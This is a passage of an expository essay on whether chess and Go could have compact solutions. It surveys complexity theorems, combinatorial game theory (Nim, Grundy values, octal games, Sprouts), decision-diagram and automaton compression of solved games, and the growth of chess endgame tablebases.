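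Two mathematicians debated the point on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Chow (2004), in *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, called the theorem "prima facie evidence" that a hard core of chess tactics will always resist simple analysis. He added that this complexity already appears on the 8 × 8 board, in endgames with inexplicable solutions. Friedman (2004), replying under the same title, was asking whether ordinary chess could have a deep theory, one that might help players judge quiet positions better even if it did not always identify the best move. He called the connection between generalised chess and this question "extremely remote". His question concerns strong play, so his reply leaves Chow's argument about exact solutions largely unanswered.

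The coincidence argument works well against a rule like the one for the stone pile. That rule isn't tied to a particular size, and Reid's rule for the square game likewise works on every board from 6 × 6 upwards. It would be very strange if a one-page rule solved chess on a board eight squares wide but not on one twelve squares wide.

The argument from the hardness theorems is much less convincing against a large solution that mixes rules with stored data. Such a solution could grow exponentially with the size of the board, as theorists expect, and still be manageable on an eight-by-eight board. Chess has about 5^64 positions, which is a factor of five for each square. The table below shows how large a solution would be if it grew by a smaller factor per square. The factors are hypothetical, since nobody knows the true one.

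| Growth per square | Gates for 64 squares | Gates for 361 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^172 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^108 |
| 1.5 | 2 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^63 |
| 1.1 | about 450 | 9 × 10^14 |

If the size grew by a factor of 1.5 per square, a solution for chess would take up a few terabytes, and a computer handling a billion gates per second would need about three minutes to evaluate a position. At the same rate, a solution for Go would be far too large to be practical. To be as small as the chess solution, it could grow by only about 7 per cent per point. The fixed-board objection therefore helps the case for solving chess more than the case for solving Go.

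The hard positions in these proofs also need room on the board. The Kalah construction uses long rows of piles to store values and keep time, and a small board may be easier simply because such constructions don't fit on it. However, solving checkers and Othello on the standard board did not reveal a rule that works only at size eight.

Chow suggests that theorists could look for polynomial-time methods for restricted classes of endgames on growing boards before looking for principles that cover all of chess. Success would identify structure that doesn't depend on the size of the board, while failure would be less informative, for the same reasons that the general theorems are inconclusive about the 8×8 board.

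### Proved, conjectured and open

| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| No polynomial-time program solves every position of generalised checkers, Go with the Japanese ko rule, or chess without a move limit | proved |
| The same holds for Hex, Othello, Kalah and chess with a generalised fifty-move rule | conjectured; true if P and PSPACE differ |
| Generalised chess with a no-repetition rule has no polynomial-size circuits | proved |
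| Generalised chess without a move limit has no polynomial-size circuits | conjectured; true unless EXPTIME collapses to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Chess on 8 × 8 or Go on 19 × 19 has no compact solution | the theorems are silent |
| Perfect play from the usual starting position has no compact description, even on growing boards | the theorems are silent |

The last row matters because the completeness theorems are about arbitrary positions, so they count only against compact strong solutions. Sensible play from the opening might never reach the contrived positions that make these games hard, and no theorem rules out a compact weak solution that avoids them.

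## Games solved by a formula, and games that lack one

The hardness theorems do not rule out a compact solution of chess on its standard board. Mathematicians have found compact solutions for many other games, usually by exploiting a feature of the rules. The question is which of those features chess and Go share.

### Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. As Čížek, Balko and Schmid (2025), in *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, recount, Charles Bouton proved the rule for perfect play in 1901. Write the pile sizes in binary and take their exclusive-or, which has a 1 in every column that contains an odd number of 1s. The player to move loses if the result is zero and wins otherwise. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

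| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result isn't zero, so the player to move can win. The only pile with a 1 in the twos column is the pile of 3. Changing that digit turns 011 into 001, so the winning move is to take two objects from this pile. That leaves 1, 4 and 5, whose exclusive-or is zero.

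The proof has two steps. If the exclusive-or is zero, any move makes it nonzero, because the move changes one pile and therefore at least one column. If it isn't zero, the player can choose a pile with a 1 in the leftmost column where the result has a 1, then flip that pile's digit in every column where the result has a 1. The leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal, and the exclusive-or becomes zero. A player who can do this once can do it on every turn until the objects run out.

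Nim with twenty piles of up to a billion objects each has about 10^180 positions, more than Go, yet a computer can use a short rule to find a perfect move in microseconds. Neural networks have had trouble learning this rule.

### Why independent parts are easy to combine

Each pile in Nim is a separate game, and a player moves in only one pile per turn. Mathematicians call a game made of separate parts like this a sum. The number of positions in a sum is the product of the number of positions in each part, so a sum of ten parts with a thousand positions each has 10^30 positions.

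Knowing who would win each part of a game isn't enough to tell who wins the sum. In the game of taking one or two stones, a pile of one and a pile of two are both wins for the player to move. But with two piles of one stone each, the player to move loses, because the opponent takes the last stone. With a pile of one and a pile of two, the player to move wins by taking one stone from the larger pile, which leaves the opponent with two piles of one.

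In the 1930s Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently found a way to give each position a number, now called its Grundy value. It is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that isn't the value of any position the player can move to. A position with no moves has value 0, and the player to move loses exactly when the value is 0. Suppose each player takes one or two stones from a pile. One stone has value 1, because the player can reach only the value 0. Two stones have value 2, because the player can reach 0 and 1. Three stones have value 0 again, because the player can reach only 1 and 2.

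The value of a sum is the exclusive-or of the values of its parts, because a part with value 5 acts like a Nim pile of five. By definition, a player can move from it to positions with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, just as a Nim player can cut a pile of five to any smaller size. The player may also be able to move to a higher value, but gains nothing by it because the opponent can then move back to 5. For the sum of ten parts, a solver therefore needs 10,000 values rather than 10^30.

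This theory applies only to impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available, and only when the player who makes the last move wins. Chess and Go meet neither condition.

### Pairing, symmetry and strategy stealing

Some games don't split into parts but still have a short strategy. Suppose two players take turns claiming squares on a 5 × 5 board, and the first to own a complete row, column or long diagonal wins. There are 3^25, or about 8.5 × 10^11, ways to fill the board with crosses, noughts and blanks. The following grid is enough to secure a draw.

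| | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | centre | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 12 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

Every number appears on two squares, and each of the 12 lines contains a matching pair. A player who always answers by taking the square with the same number gets at least one square in every line, so the opponent can't complete a line. If the opponent takes the centre, or the matching square is already taken, the player can go anywhere, since an extra square does no harm. The first player can take the centre and then use the same grid. Claimeven, the Connect Four rule, is also a pairing strategy.

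The grid is a compact weak solution but not a strong one, because following it can mean missing a win.

Chomp is a game in which a short proof reveals little about good moves. Two players take turns biting a rectangular bar of chocolate whose bottom-left square is poisoned. Each bite removes a chosen square and every remaining square that is neither below it nor to its left. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

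In Chomp, the first player can win on any bar with more than one square. Suppose the first player bites off only the top-right square. If that move doesn't win, the opponent has a winning reply. But every bite includes the top-right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply and reached the same position. The argument for Hex is similar. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since the extra stone would do no harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

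These strategy-stealing arguments give an ultra-weak solution for every board size at once, but they don't identify a winning move. For some bars in Chomp, a different idea does:

- On a square bar, the first player bites at the square diagonally next to the poison. This leaves one row and one column of equal length, and the player then copies every bite on the other arm.
- On a bar with two rows, the first player takes the top-right square. After every later turn, the player again leaves the top row one square shorter than the bottom row.

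With three rows, working backward from the end gives these winning first bites:

| Columns | Winning first bite | Squares left, from bottom row to top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 square from the top row | 2, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 2 squares from each of the top two rows | 3, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 2 squares from each of the top two rows | 4, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 2 squares from the top row | 5, 5, 3 |
| 6 | 3 squares from each of the top two rows | 6, 3, 3 |
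| 7 | 3 squares from the top row | 7, 7, 4 |
| 8 | 4 squares from each of the top two rows | 8, 4, 4 |

The bites get larger on average, but they switch between one row and two with no obvious pattern. Nobody has found a rule that gives the winning bite for every rectangle.

### Splitting a Go endgame

Late in a game of Go, walls of safe stones often divide the board into regions that no longer affect one another, so the position is a sum of smaller games, one for each region.

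Grundy values don't apply to Go endgames, because Black and White have different moves. Berlekamp and Wolfe used a broader theory in which a region's value can be a number, but can also show who gains by moving there first. They simplified the regions by deducting one point from a player for each move, which makes many of the values easy to add and compare. A player can then find the best move by studying each region separately, without searching through the orders in which play could switch between regions.

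The method works only if walls separate the board into independent regions. A ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a stone, breaks this independence, because a player who can't recapture at once has to make a threat elsewhere first.

### Short rules with long answers

Games that split into independent heaps can still be very hard. Richard Guy introduced a family of them, the octal games, in 1956. Each has a code such as 0.137. The first digit after the point shows what a player may do when taking one token from a heap, the second when taking two, and so on. Each digit is the sum of the values for the moves allowed: 1 for taking the whole heap, 2 for leaving one smaller heap, and 4 for splitting the rest into two heaps.

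The game of taking one or two stones has the code 0.33. *Octal Games on Graphs* (2016) notes that the Grundy value of a pile is the remainder when its size is divided by three. The other periods below come from *Misère Games and Misère Quotients*.

| Game | Moves | Values eventually repeat every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33 | take one or two | 3 |
| Kayles, 0.77 | take one or two, and split the rest if desired | 12 |
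| Dawson's Kayles, 0.07 | take two, and split the rest if desired | 34 |
| 0.106 | take a heap of one, or take three from a larger heap and leave one heap or two | 328,226,140,474 |

The rules of 0.106 fit in one sentence, but a player relying on its period would need a table of at least 328 billion values. That table would still be a compact solution because it covers heaps of every size.

A computer can prove that such a pattern lasts forever. Suppose the values appear to repeat with period p from heap size n₀ onwards, and no move takes more than k tokens. Guy and Cedric Smith proved that it is enough to check that heaps of n and n + p tokens have the same value for every n from n₀ up to 2n₀ + p + k. For larger n, any move from n + p leaves at least one heap so large that shortening it by p doesn't change its value. The moves from n + p therefore lead to the same values as the moves from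 n, so the pattern continues. For 0.106, the check requires values for heaps of more than 650 billion tokens.

If players can't split heaps and can take only up to a fixed number of tokens, the values always repeat, because each value depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones, and those have finitely many combinations. This argument fails once splitting is allowed. Guy conjectured that every octal game with a finite code is periodic anyway. This is still unproven, and *The Sprague-Grundy function for some selective compound games* (2018) points out that the conjecture sets no upper limit on the period. Even if Guy is right, the period of a particular game could be too long for anyone to find.

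In Grundy's game, a move splits one heap into two unequal heaps. Dailly, Duchêne and colleagues (2018), in *Partition games*, report that nobody has observed any regularity in its values. They studied related games in which players only split heaps, and found that small changes to the rules can make a formula appear or disappear:

| A move splits one heap into | Grundy value of a heap of n |
| --- | --- |
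| two heaps | 0 if n is odd, 1 if n is even |
| three heaps | (n − 1)/2, rounded down |
| two, three or four heaps | n − 1 |
| two or three heaps | no formula known |

Allowing a split into four makes the rules slightly longer but the solution much shorter, because a heap of n then acts like a Nim pile of n − 1. As with the cellular automaton rules, the length of a game's rules doesn't reliably predict the length of its solution.

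Urban Larsson and Johan Wästlund studied heap games in which a move can add tokens to some heaps while removing them from others. They proved that these games can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether two of them have the same winning positions. Like the theorems about growing boards, this result concerns infinitely many positions and does not rule out a compact solution for a single board.

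### Programs that look for the rule

People found the rules for Nim and square Chomp, but Liang's program searches for such rules automatically, in the form of finite automata. Its input is a game whose positions are strings of symbols and whose moves replace one short piece of the string with another. In octal games, an "o" stands for a token and an "x" for a gap between heaps, so "xooxox" means a heap of two and a heap of one. Taking one token from inside a heap and splitting the rest replaces "ooo" with "oxo". A symbol at the front of the string records whose rules apply, so the program can handle games where the two players have different moves.

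The program first works out who wins many small positions. It then compares the beginnings of strings, and treats two beginnings as the same state if they give the same winner with every ending it tries. When no new states turn up, it has a candidate automaton, which might be wrong because the program tried only endings of up to 30 symbols.

Next, the program checks three conditions:

1. The automaton must label every position with no moves as lost.
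2. Every move from a position labelled lost must lead to one labelled won.
3. Every position labelled won must have a move to one labelled lost.

These conditions cover infinitely many positions, but the program can check them in a finite number of steps by building further automata for the positions that a move leads to or comes from and comparing the automata. Nobody knows how to run GistNoesis's similar test of a chess network without visiting every position.

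One of the games Liang solved has the code 0.04 for one player and 0.03 for the other. Both players take two tokens on each turn, but the 0.04 player must split what is left into two heaps and the 0.03 player can't split it. The program found and verified a 25-state automaton for this game in 2.4 seconds. Of the 2,556 games with two-digit codes, the program solved 2,220, about 87 per cent. In 258 of the others, it ran out of memory or passed its limit of 500 states. In the remaining 78, it found an automaton that fitted the small positions it had tested but failed the proof.

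Those 78 failures show why a pattern that fits every tested position still needs a proof. The 258 overflows don't prove that those games lack a simple rule, because the program can miss one. Some of the unsolved games already had complete solutions through Grundy values. Finite automata also can't express every simple rule. A machine with a fixed number of states can't check whether two piles of unlimited size are equal, so it can't solve even two-pile Nim when each token is a separate symbol.

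Proving that an automaton exists may also be much easier than finding it. In Kotzig's Nim, players move a token around a circle by a number of steps chosen from a fixed list, and the token can't land on the same cell twice. A single-author preprint by Liang offers a proof that an automaton exists for every list. But the number of states grew so fast that the program found one only for some lists whose longest step was three or less.

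A version of Treblecross gives the most useful comparison with chess. Players take turns placing tokens on a strip of n cells. Nobody may make three in a row, and a player who can't move loses. Liang and Muxi Li proved that on an empty strip, the first player loses if n leaves a remainder of 0, 2, 3, 6 or 9 when divided by 10, and wins otherwise. In their proof, one player can always keep the game within a special class of positions. Liang's program can't produce an automaton for all positions, and the number of states grows in a way that suggests no such automaton exists.

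A game can have a simple weak solution even if its full set of positions seems to have no simple description. For chess to have such a solution, it would need its own class of manageable positions, and nobody has found one.

Liang leaves two-dimensional boards as an open problem. Automata that move around a plane are much harder to analyze than those that read a string, and many questions about them have no general algorithm. On a board of fixed size, a program can read the squares in order as one long string, as programmers have done to store positions of the game Breakthrough. This always works in principle, but the resulting automaton may be about as large as the table it replaces.

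### A pattern that nobody has proved

Sprouts starts with n spots on a sheet of paper. On each turn, a player joins two spots with a curve, or one spot to itself, and puts a new spot on the curve. Curves can't cross, no spot can have more than three curve ends, and a player who can't move loses. The n spots have room for 3n ends. Each move uses two and adds a new spot with room for one more, so a game lasts at most 3n − 1 moves.

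John Conway and Michael Paterson invented Sprouts in 1967 and meant it to be hard to analyse. A proof by hand for six spots took 49 pages. In 1991 David Applegate, Guy Jacobson and Daniel Sleator solved every case up to 11 spots by computer and conjectured that the first player wins exactly when the number of spots leaves a remainder of 3, 4 or 5 when divided by six.

Čížek and colleagues have solved 42 more cases. A curve can cut the paper into regions that no longer affect each other, so their program computes Grundy values for the regions separately. The solved cases now include every n up to 62, plus 27 larger values up to 104, and all 89 agree with the conjecture. The hardest case took 24 days on 512 processor cores.

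The conjecture was suggested by 11 of those cases and has held in the 78 found since. It could still fail, as the pattern in one-row Go did at length 16. But if it is true, a one-line formula answers a question about Sprouts that takes a great deal of computation to settle by search. The known proofs store about 90 Grundy values for six spots, 50,000 for 24, a million for 42 and a billion for 60, while the formula only needs a division by six. A rapidly growing search therefore doesn't show that the answer is complicated. This counts in favour of the optimists, although the formula gives only the winner, and a player would still have to find the moves.

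### How much of this carries over to chess and Go

Chess positions rarely split into independent parts. Queens, rooks and bishops act across the whole board, and a threat to the king can interrupt play anywhere. Some endings with blocked pawns do divide into separate areas, but the kings can often move between them. A theory of sums might solve a few families of endings, but it wouldn't help much with positions where most of the pieces are still on the board.

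Go has much more of this structure, since its endgames regularly break into separate regions. A solver could stop searching once the board had divided and add up the values of the regions, much as the checkers solvers stopped when they reached their database. But the regions form only after many moves, and the solver would still have to search everything that could happen before then, including ko fights, so the search might remain infeasible even with enormous savings.

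Chess and Go both start from symmetrical positions, but copying the opponent's moves isn't a reliable strategy in either. In chess, Black can lose in four moves by copying White: 1. c4 c5 2. Qa4 Qa5 3. Qc6 Qc3 4. Qxc8 is checkmate. In Go, Black can take the centre and then answer each White move on the opposite side of the board, but this fails when the matching groups meet in the middle and White captures first. Copying works in Chomp because a bite on one arm never affects the other.

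Strategy stealing applies to Go because Go allows passing. As in Shannon's version of chess with passes, the player who moves first can get at least a draw, provided White gets no extra points for moving second. Real games give White those points, so the argument no longer works. Even without them, it wouldn't identify which moves to play, just as it doesn't in Hex.

Regular patterns like those in octal games would help only if they appeared early. Chess is played on a single board size, 64 squares, so a pattern that begins after a trillion cases wouldn't help. The results for small Go boards don't yet show a usable pattern.

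The best-understood compact solutions rely on features that chess mostly lacks and Go has mainly in the endgame. This makes a short formula unlikely for both, especially for chess. The same pattern is weaker evidence against a large solution that combines many partial rules with stored exceptions, because solving the games discussed here did not require one.

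## How far the tables of solved games compress

A large solution that mixes rules with stored exceptions would in effect be a heavily compressed table. Programmers have compressed complete tables for several games, so we can measure how much space such tables take and how quickly that space grows with the size of the game. These measurements are only upper limits on the space needed, because a better format might shrink the same table further.

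### Decision diagrams

Much of this work uses binary decision diagrams, which store a yes-or-no function by merging identical sub-cases. Take a strip of three cells, each empty or full, and suppose we want to store the set of strips with at least two full cells. Asking about the cells one after another gives a tree with seven questions and eight answers, but some of them are redundant. If the first two cells agree, they already settle the answer, so we can skip the third. If they differ, the answer depends only on the third cell, whichever of the two was full, so a single question covers both cases. Four questions remain:

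| Question | If empty | If full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. First cell | go to B | go to C |
| B. Second cell, when the first is empty | not in the set | go to D |
| C. Second cell, when the first is full | go to D | in the set |
| D. Third cell | not in the set | in the set |

For larger sets the saving can be enormous. A program can also work out the diagram for the union, overlap or difference of two sets from their diagrams, without listing any members.

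The order of the questions can greatly change the size of the diagram. Suppose we want the set of arrangements of n pairs of cells in which at least one pair is completely full. If we ask about both cells of a pair before moving on to the next pair, the diagram has 2n + 2 nodes, counting the two final answers. If we ask about the first cell of every pair before the second cell of any, each combination of full first cells needs its own branch, and the diagram has 2^(n+1) nodes. With 30 pairs, the first order needs 62 nodes and the second about two billion. *On the Complexity of BDDs for State Space Search* (Edelkamp and Kissmann, 2011) gives these formulas and uses them to prove a theorem about Connect Four.

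### Connect Four in 89.6 gigabytes

Böck produced the first complete table of Connect Four values by storing it as decision diagrams. His encoding uses one yes-or-no variable for each cell, including those in a spare row on top, and one for whose turn it is, 50 in all. In each column, the lowest empty cell is marked 1 and every cell above it 0. Discs below the empty cells are marked 1 if they belong to the first player and 0 if they belong to the second. A column with a first-player disc at the bottom and a second-player disc on top of it reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 from the bottom up. The more obvious encoding, with two variables per cell, needs 85.

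The program first works forward from the diagram for the empty board. It computes the set of all positions after one move, then after two, and so on up to 42, dropping finished games before each step. For each possible move, it selects all the positions where that move is legal and changes the relevant variables in all of them at once.

It then applies retrograde analysis to whole sets of positions, working backward from the full board and sorting all the positions at each stage of the game into won, drawn and lost. The solution took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the result takes up 89.6 GB. An earlier team had estimated that its own mixture of diagrams and ordinary search would need 93 days and 192 GB.

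Counting a game's positions in sets can be much faster than counting them one at a time. According to Edelkamp and Kissmann, Tromp's program took about 10,000 hours to count the legal positions of Connect Four by ordinary search, while theirs took about 15 hours using binary decision diagrams, which represent sets of positions. Böck's count took two and a quarter hours on a newer machine.

The diagrams take 89.6 GB for 4.5 × 10^12 positions, or about 0.16 bits per position. An uncompressed value with three possibilities takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the diagrams save a factor of ten. Part of that saving comes from the rarity of draws. After 27 moves, for example, the first player is winning in 52 per cent of positions and losing in 47 per cent, and only about 1 per cent are drawn. A code that used only these frequencies would need about 1.1 bits per position. The diagrams for this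 stage take 10.2 GB, or 0.4 bits per position, and a third of the positions are finished games whose result is visible on the board. The diagrams therefore capture real regularities in the values, but at the hardest stage these regularities save much less than a factor of ten.

The set of legal positions compresses far better than the values of those positions. A diagram with about 60 million nodes describes every legal position in the game, but the values of the positions after 27 moves take more than 1.1 billion nodes, even though those positions are fewer than 5 per cent of the total. Tromp's count of legal Go positions exploited the same kind of simplicity in the rules for legality, so its success is a poor guide to how well the values of Go positions would compress.

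The diagrams are also far larger than the smallest solution of Connect Four. Tromp had earlier built a database of the values after eight moves, and ordinary search can solve any later position in seconds. At two bits each, the values of the 184,275 positions after eight moves fit in about 46 kilobytes, roughly two million times less than Böck's table. Böck's search program can find the fastest win from the empty board in 128 seconds without any stored values. So Connect Four has a compact solution, but nobody could have guessed its size from the 89.6 GB table. That solution depends on the game being small enough to search, and chess is too large.

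### Why four in a row defeats the diagrams

Edelkamp and Kissmann explain part of the difficulty with a two-part theorem. If play continued after someone completed a line, a small diagram could represent all the positions after any given number of moves. On a board of n cells, the diagram would need at most a constant multiple of n^5 nodes, because it would only have to count the discs of each colour and check that none floats above an empty cell.

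The second half concerns the condition that ends the game. Any diagram that recognises four in a row grows exponentially with the shorter side of the board, whatever the order of the questions. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Colour the cells black and white so that every horizontal or vertical line of four covers two of each, and fill in all the black cells. The question is then whether two neighbouring white cells are both full. Fixing some cells never makes a diagram larger, so it is enough to show that this simpler question needs a large one.
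2. Take any order of questions and cut it in the middle. This divides the board into cells that come early and cells that come late. However the order runs, the number of neighbouring pairs with one cell in each part is at least roughly the length of the shorter side.
3. Keep only pairs that don't share a cell, which leaves at least a seventh of them, and set every other cell to empty. What remains is the earlier example of n pairs in its bad order, with every first cell before any second cell.

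The diagram therefore needs at least about 2^(s/7) nodes, where s is the board's shorter side. On the standard board s is 6, so the bound is less than two nodes. The theorem describes how diagrams grow as boards get larger, but it gives no useful bound for the standard board.

When Edelkamp and Kissmann let play continue past completed lines on the standard board, the number of positions rose, but the diagrams shrank and the running time fell from 4 hours 48 minutes to 11 minutes. The proof covers only encodings that give each cell its own variables for empty, red and yellow. Edelkamp and Kissmann believe the diagrams would also grow exponentially under any other encoding, but they did not prove it. A better encoding can still make a practical difference. Böck's encoding reduced the diagram for all legal positions from 95 million nodes to 60 million, and with the usual encoding his machine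 ran out of memory before solving the game.

Neither half of the theorem rules out a compact solution in some other form, because a table with no small diagram may still follow from a simple calculation. A short program can recognise four in a row by checking the board's 69 lines. The computer scientist Randal Bryant proved that, for every order of questions, some digit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) nodes, yet the method of multiplication taught in school is simple.

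### Solving a game without listing its positions

Compressing a finished table saves space, but someone has to compute the table first. Considine's method, like Böck's, keeps sets of positions compressed throughout the computation. It stores each set as a finite automaton that reads the board one square at a time. The automaton is much like a decision diagram, except that a square can have more than two possible contents.

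An automaton can carry out a move by relabeling its steps. Suppose a white pawn advances from one square to the empty square in front of it. The program first narrows the set to positions with a white pawn on the first square and nothing on the second. The automaton then accepts only "white pawn" at the first square and only "empty" at the second, so the program swaps those two labels. The automaton now describes the positions after the move, and the relabeling leaves its number of states unchanged, however many positions it covers.

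The program repeats this for every possible move and takes the union of the results. The union of two automata with a and b states can have as many as a × b states. In practice Considine found growth much closer to linear, but he has no proof that it stays that way. He also expects the total work to rise exponentially with the number of moves analysed, so the method helps only if that work rises more slowly than the number of positions.

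He measures success by an exponent c, where a set of n positions takes up n^c units of space. If c = 1, each position takes up the same space however large the game gets. If c = 0.5, a set a million times larger takes up only a thousand times as much space.

Nim compresses even better. With ten heaps of up to a thousand sticks each, the game has about 10^30 positions, but an automaton that recognizes the lost positions needs only about ten thousand states. After reading each heap, it has to record only the exclusive-or of the heap sizes so far.

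The main test was Breakthrough, a game where each player starts with two rows of pawns. Pawns move straight or diagonally forward and capture diagonally, and the first player to get a pawn to the far side wins. Considine estimated an exponent of 0.45 for the positions that play can reach, and roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for the sets he needed to solve the game. At the rates for the solving sets, a trillion positions need between a million and 250 million units. Here too, the positions that can arise seem easier to describe than the positions that are won.

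On a 2016 laptop with 16 GB of memory, he solved six board sizes for which he could find no earlier solution, including the board five squares wide and six high, which others had tried and failed to solve. His solution of the 6 × 6 board was unfinished when he published, but it covered more than 7 × 10^15 positions, more than twice as many as the supercomputer solution of Pentago. It stored about 49,000 positions per byte on average. The best-compressed set stored 9.5 × 10^13 lost positions in 640,000 states, or about 12 million positions per byte. The checkers database with up to ten pieces stores 154 positions per byte.

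Considine also tried the method on chess and on Amazons, in which players move queens and shoot arrows that block squares permanently. He reported smaller gains for both. The space required still seemed to grow more slowly than the number of positions, but he published no exponent for either game.

### Chess endgames get no cheaper as they grow

Chess tablebases show how storage per position changes as pieces are added, because programmers have built complete sets for each number of pieces up to seven. The most compact set in common use is Syzygy, by the programmer Ronald de Man. It stores each position's result and the distance to the next capture or pawn move. In 2018 Bojun Guo used de Man's program to generate all the seven-piece tables in five months, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The exact number of positions with each number of pieces is known, under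 the definition in Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames*. The last column below divides the size of the files by that count.

| Pieces on the board | Positions | Size of the Syzygy tables | Bits per position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 4.3 MB | 0.27 |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 980 MB | 0.30 |
| 6 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 160 GB | 0.34 |
| 7 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 18.4 TB | 0.35 |
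| 8 | 3.8 × 10^16 | about 2,000 TB (estimate) | about 0.4 |

The storage needed per position rises slightly from row to row. Between five and seven pieces, the number of positions grew by a factor of about 16,000 and the files by a factor of about 19,000, so file size scales as the number of positions raised to a power just above 1. The pattern is the same without the distances, since the results alone take about 0.12 bits per position with five pieces and 0.15 with six.

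Syzygy's format might limit how far the tables compress, since it compresses them in blocks. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues tested three general-purpose methods against it in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*. All of them store only results and use no knowledge of chess beyond its symmetries.

| Method | Four pieces | Five pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision trees with shared branches | 4.5 MiB | 1,373 MiB |
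| Decision diagrams | 2.7 MiB | 783 MiB |
| Lists of simplified logical conditions | 2.0 MiB | 635 MiB |
| Syzygy, results only | 1.2 MiB | 377 MiB |

Syzygy's tables are the smallest but also the slowest to look up. With five pieces, a lookup takes about 15 times as long as in an uncompressed file, partly because Syzygy has to search through captures. From four pieces to five, the tables grew by a factor of about 300 under all four methods, while the number of positions grew by a factor of 207. So the size of the decision diagrams also grows here as the number of positions raised to a power slightly above 1.

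More than 90 per cent of the possible inputs to a five-piece table are illegal positions or mirror images of others. Nobody will look these up, so a program can fill in whatever answers make the diagram smallest. In this comparison, doing so cut the number of nodes by more than half. Böck's diagrams represent exactly the legal positions of each value, so the same method might shrink his table.

Gomboc and colleagues also stored all the five-piece endings in one diagram, so that different endings could share parts. This saved only another 9 per cent after the first trick. If short rules applied across many kinds of ending, as Regan hoped, one might expect more sharing. But diagrams can share only identical parts, so sharing would not capture a rule that takes a slightly different form in each ending.

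Checkers follows the same pattern as chess, with fewer bits per position. Chinook's *Endgame Databases* lists about 4.4 × 10^11 positions with up to eight pieces, stored in almost 2.7 GB, or 0.049 bits each. The ten-piece database covers nearly ninety times as many positions at 0.052 bits each.

Adding pieces differs from enlarging a board, however. Endings with very few pieces are often lopsided and easy to compress, so tables may get harder to compress partly because endings with more pieces are more balanced. This effect could weaken as the number of pieces grows.

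### Eight pieces in 2026

Nobody has a complete set of eight-piece tables. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set that Marc Bourzutschky computed and Niklas Fiekas helped put online. The set covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote unless something is captured first. To solve an ordinary ending with pawns, a program needs tables for everything the pawns might turn into. Rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, for example, depends on 175 other eight-piece endings. When the facing pawns are the only pawns on the board, any change of material is a capture, which leads to an existing seven-piece table.

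The set contains about 5 × 10^14 positions, or 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, and takes up 63 TiB. Yet it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in real games. Lichess considers the full eight-piece set "not on the horizon", but Bourzutschky and Fiekas have started on nine-piece positions with two such pairs of pawns.

Memory is one obstacle to the full set of eight-piece tables. In *Tablebase suggestion*, De Man, posting as syzygy (2026), calculates that the largest of these tables without pawns would need 37.2 TB of shared memory at one byte per position. In the same thread, Kryukov (2026) puts the largest eight-piece ending at 8.7 × 10^13 positions, about a fifth as many as all the seven-piece endings combined.

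Gomboc and colleagues suggest that programmers could generate chess tables in compressed form from the start, without listing every position. This would apply Considine's approach to chess endgames. How well it worked would depend on the exponent, and the existing tables are not encouraging.

### What the exponents imply for chess and Go

The next table is arithmetic, not a forecast. It raises the number of legal positions in each game to the exponents measured for Breakthrough.

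| Exponent | Units for chess (4.8 × 10^44 positions) | Units for Go (2.1 × 10^170 positions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 10^20 | 10^77 |
| 0.5 | 10^22 | 10^85 |
| 0.6 | 10^27 | 10^102 |
| 0.7 | 10^31 | 10^119 |

Suppose we set a very generous limit of 10^25 units, which at one byte each would fill ten trillion one-terabyte drives. Chess would fit with an exponent of 0.56 or less, which is within the range for Breakthrough. Go would need an exponent of 0.147 or less. To fit in 10^14 bytes, roughly the combined size of the seven-piece tables and the partial eight-piece set, chess would need an exponent of 0.31 and Go 0.08.

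Time is a problem as well as storage. A computer that processed a billion automaton states per second would take about 300,000 years to go through 10^22 of them once. Retrograde analysis needs many such passes, and finding the longest seven-piece win already took more than a thousand.

There are good reasons to doubt that the Breakthrough exponents apply to chess. Breakthrough has one kind of piece, which moves one square at a time and never backward, so every game ends within a fixed number of moves. In Breakthrough, an automaton that reads the board row by row can discard most of the information about a row once it has read the nearby rows. In chess, a rook at the top of the board can affect a king at the bottom, so the automaton must carry much more information from one row to the next. Edelkamp and Kissmann suspect that chess is among the worst games for decision diagrams, because checkmate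 and pawn captures both depend on combinations of neighbouring squares. The extrapolation is also very long, from sets of at most about 10^16 positions to 4.8 × 10^44.

The endgame tables are direct evidence from chess, and they give an exponent of about 1, meaning that table size grows roughly in proportion to the number of positions. If all of chess needed an average of 0.35 bits per position, as the seven-piece endings do, a table of the whole game would take about 2 × 10^43 bytes.

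With an exponent of 0.147, the automaton for Go would have only 10^25 states. Halfway down the board, it needs separate states for any two upper halves that would give different results with at least one lower half. There are roughly 10^85 legal ways to fill the upper half, so an average of 10^60 of them would have to share each state, giving the same result as one another with every lower half. That seems very unlikely in a game where a single extra liberty can decide whether a large group lives.

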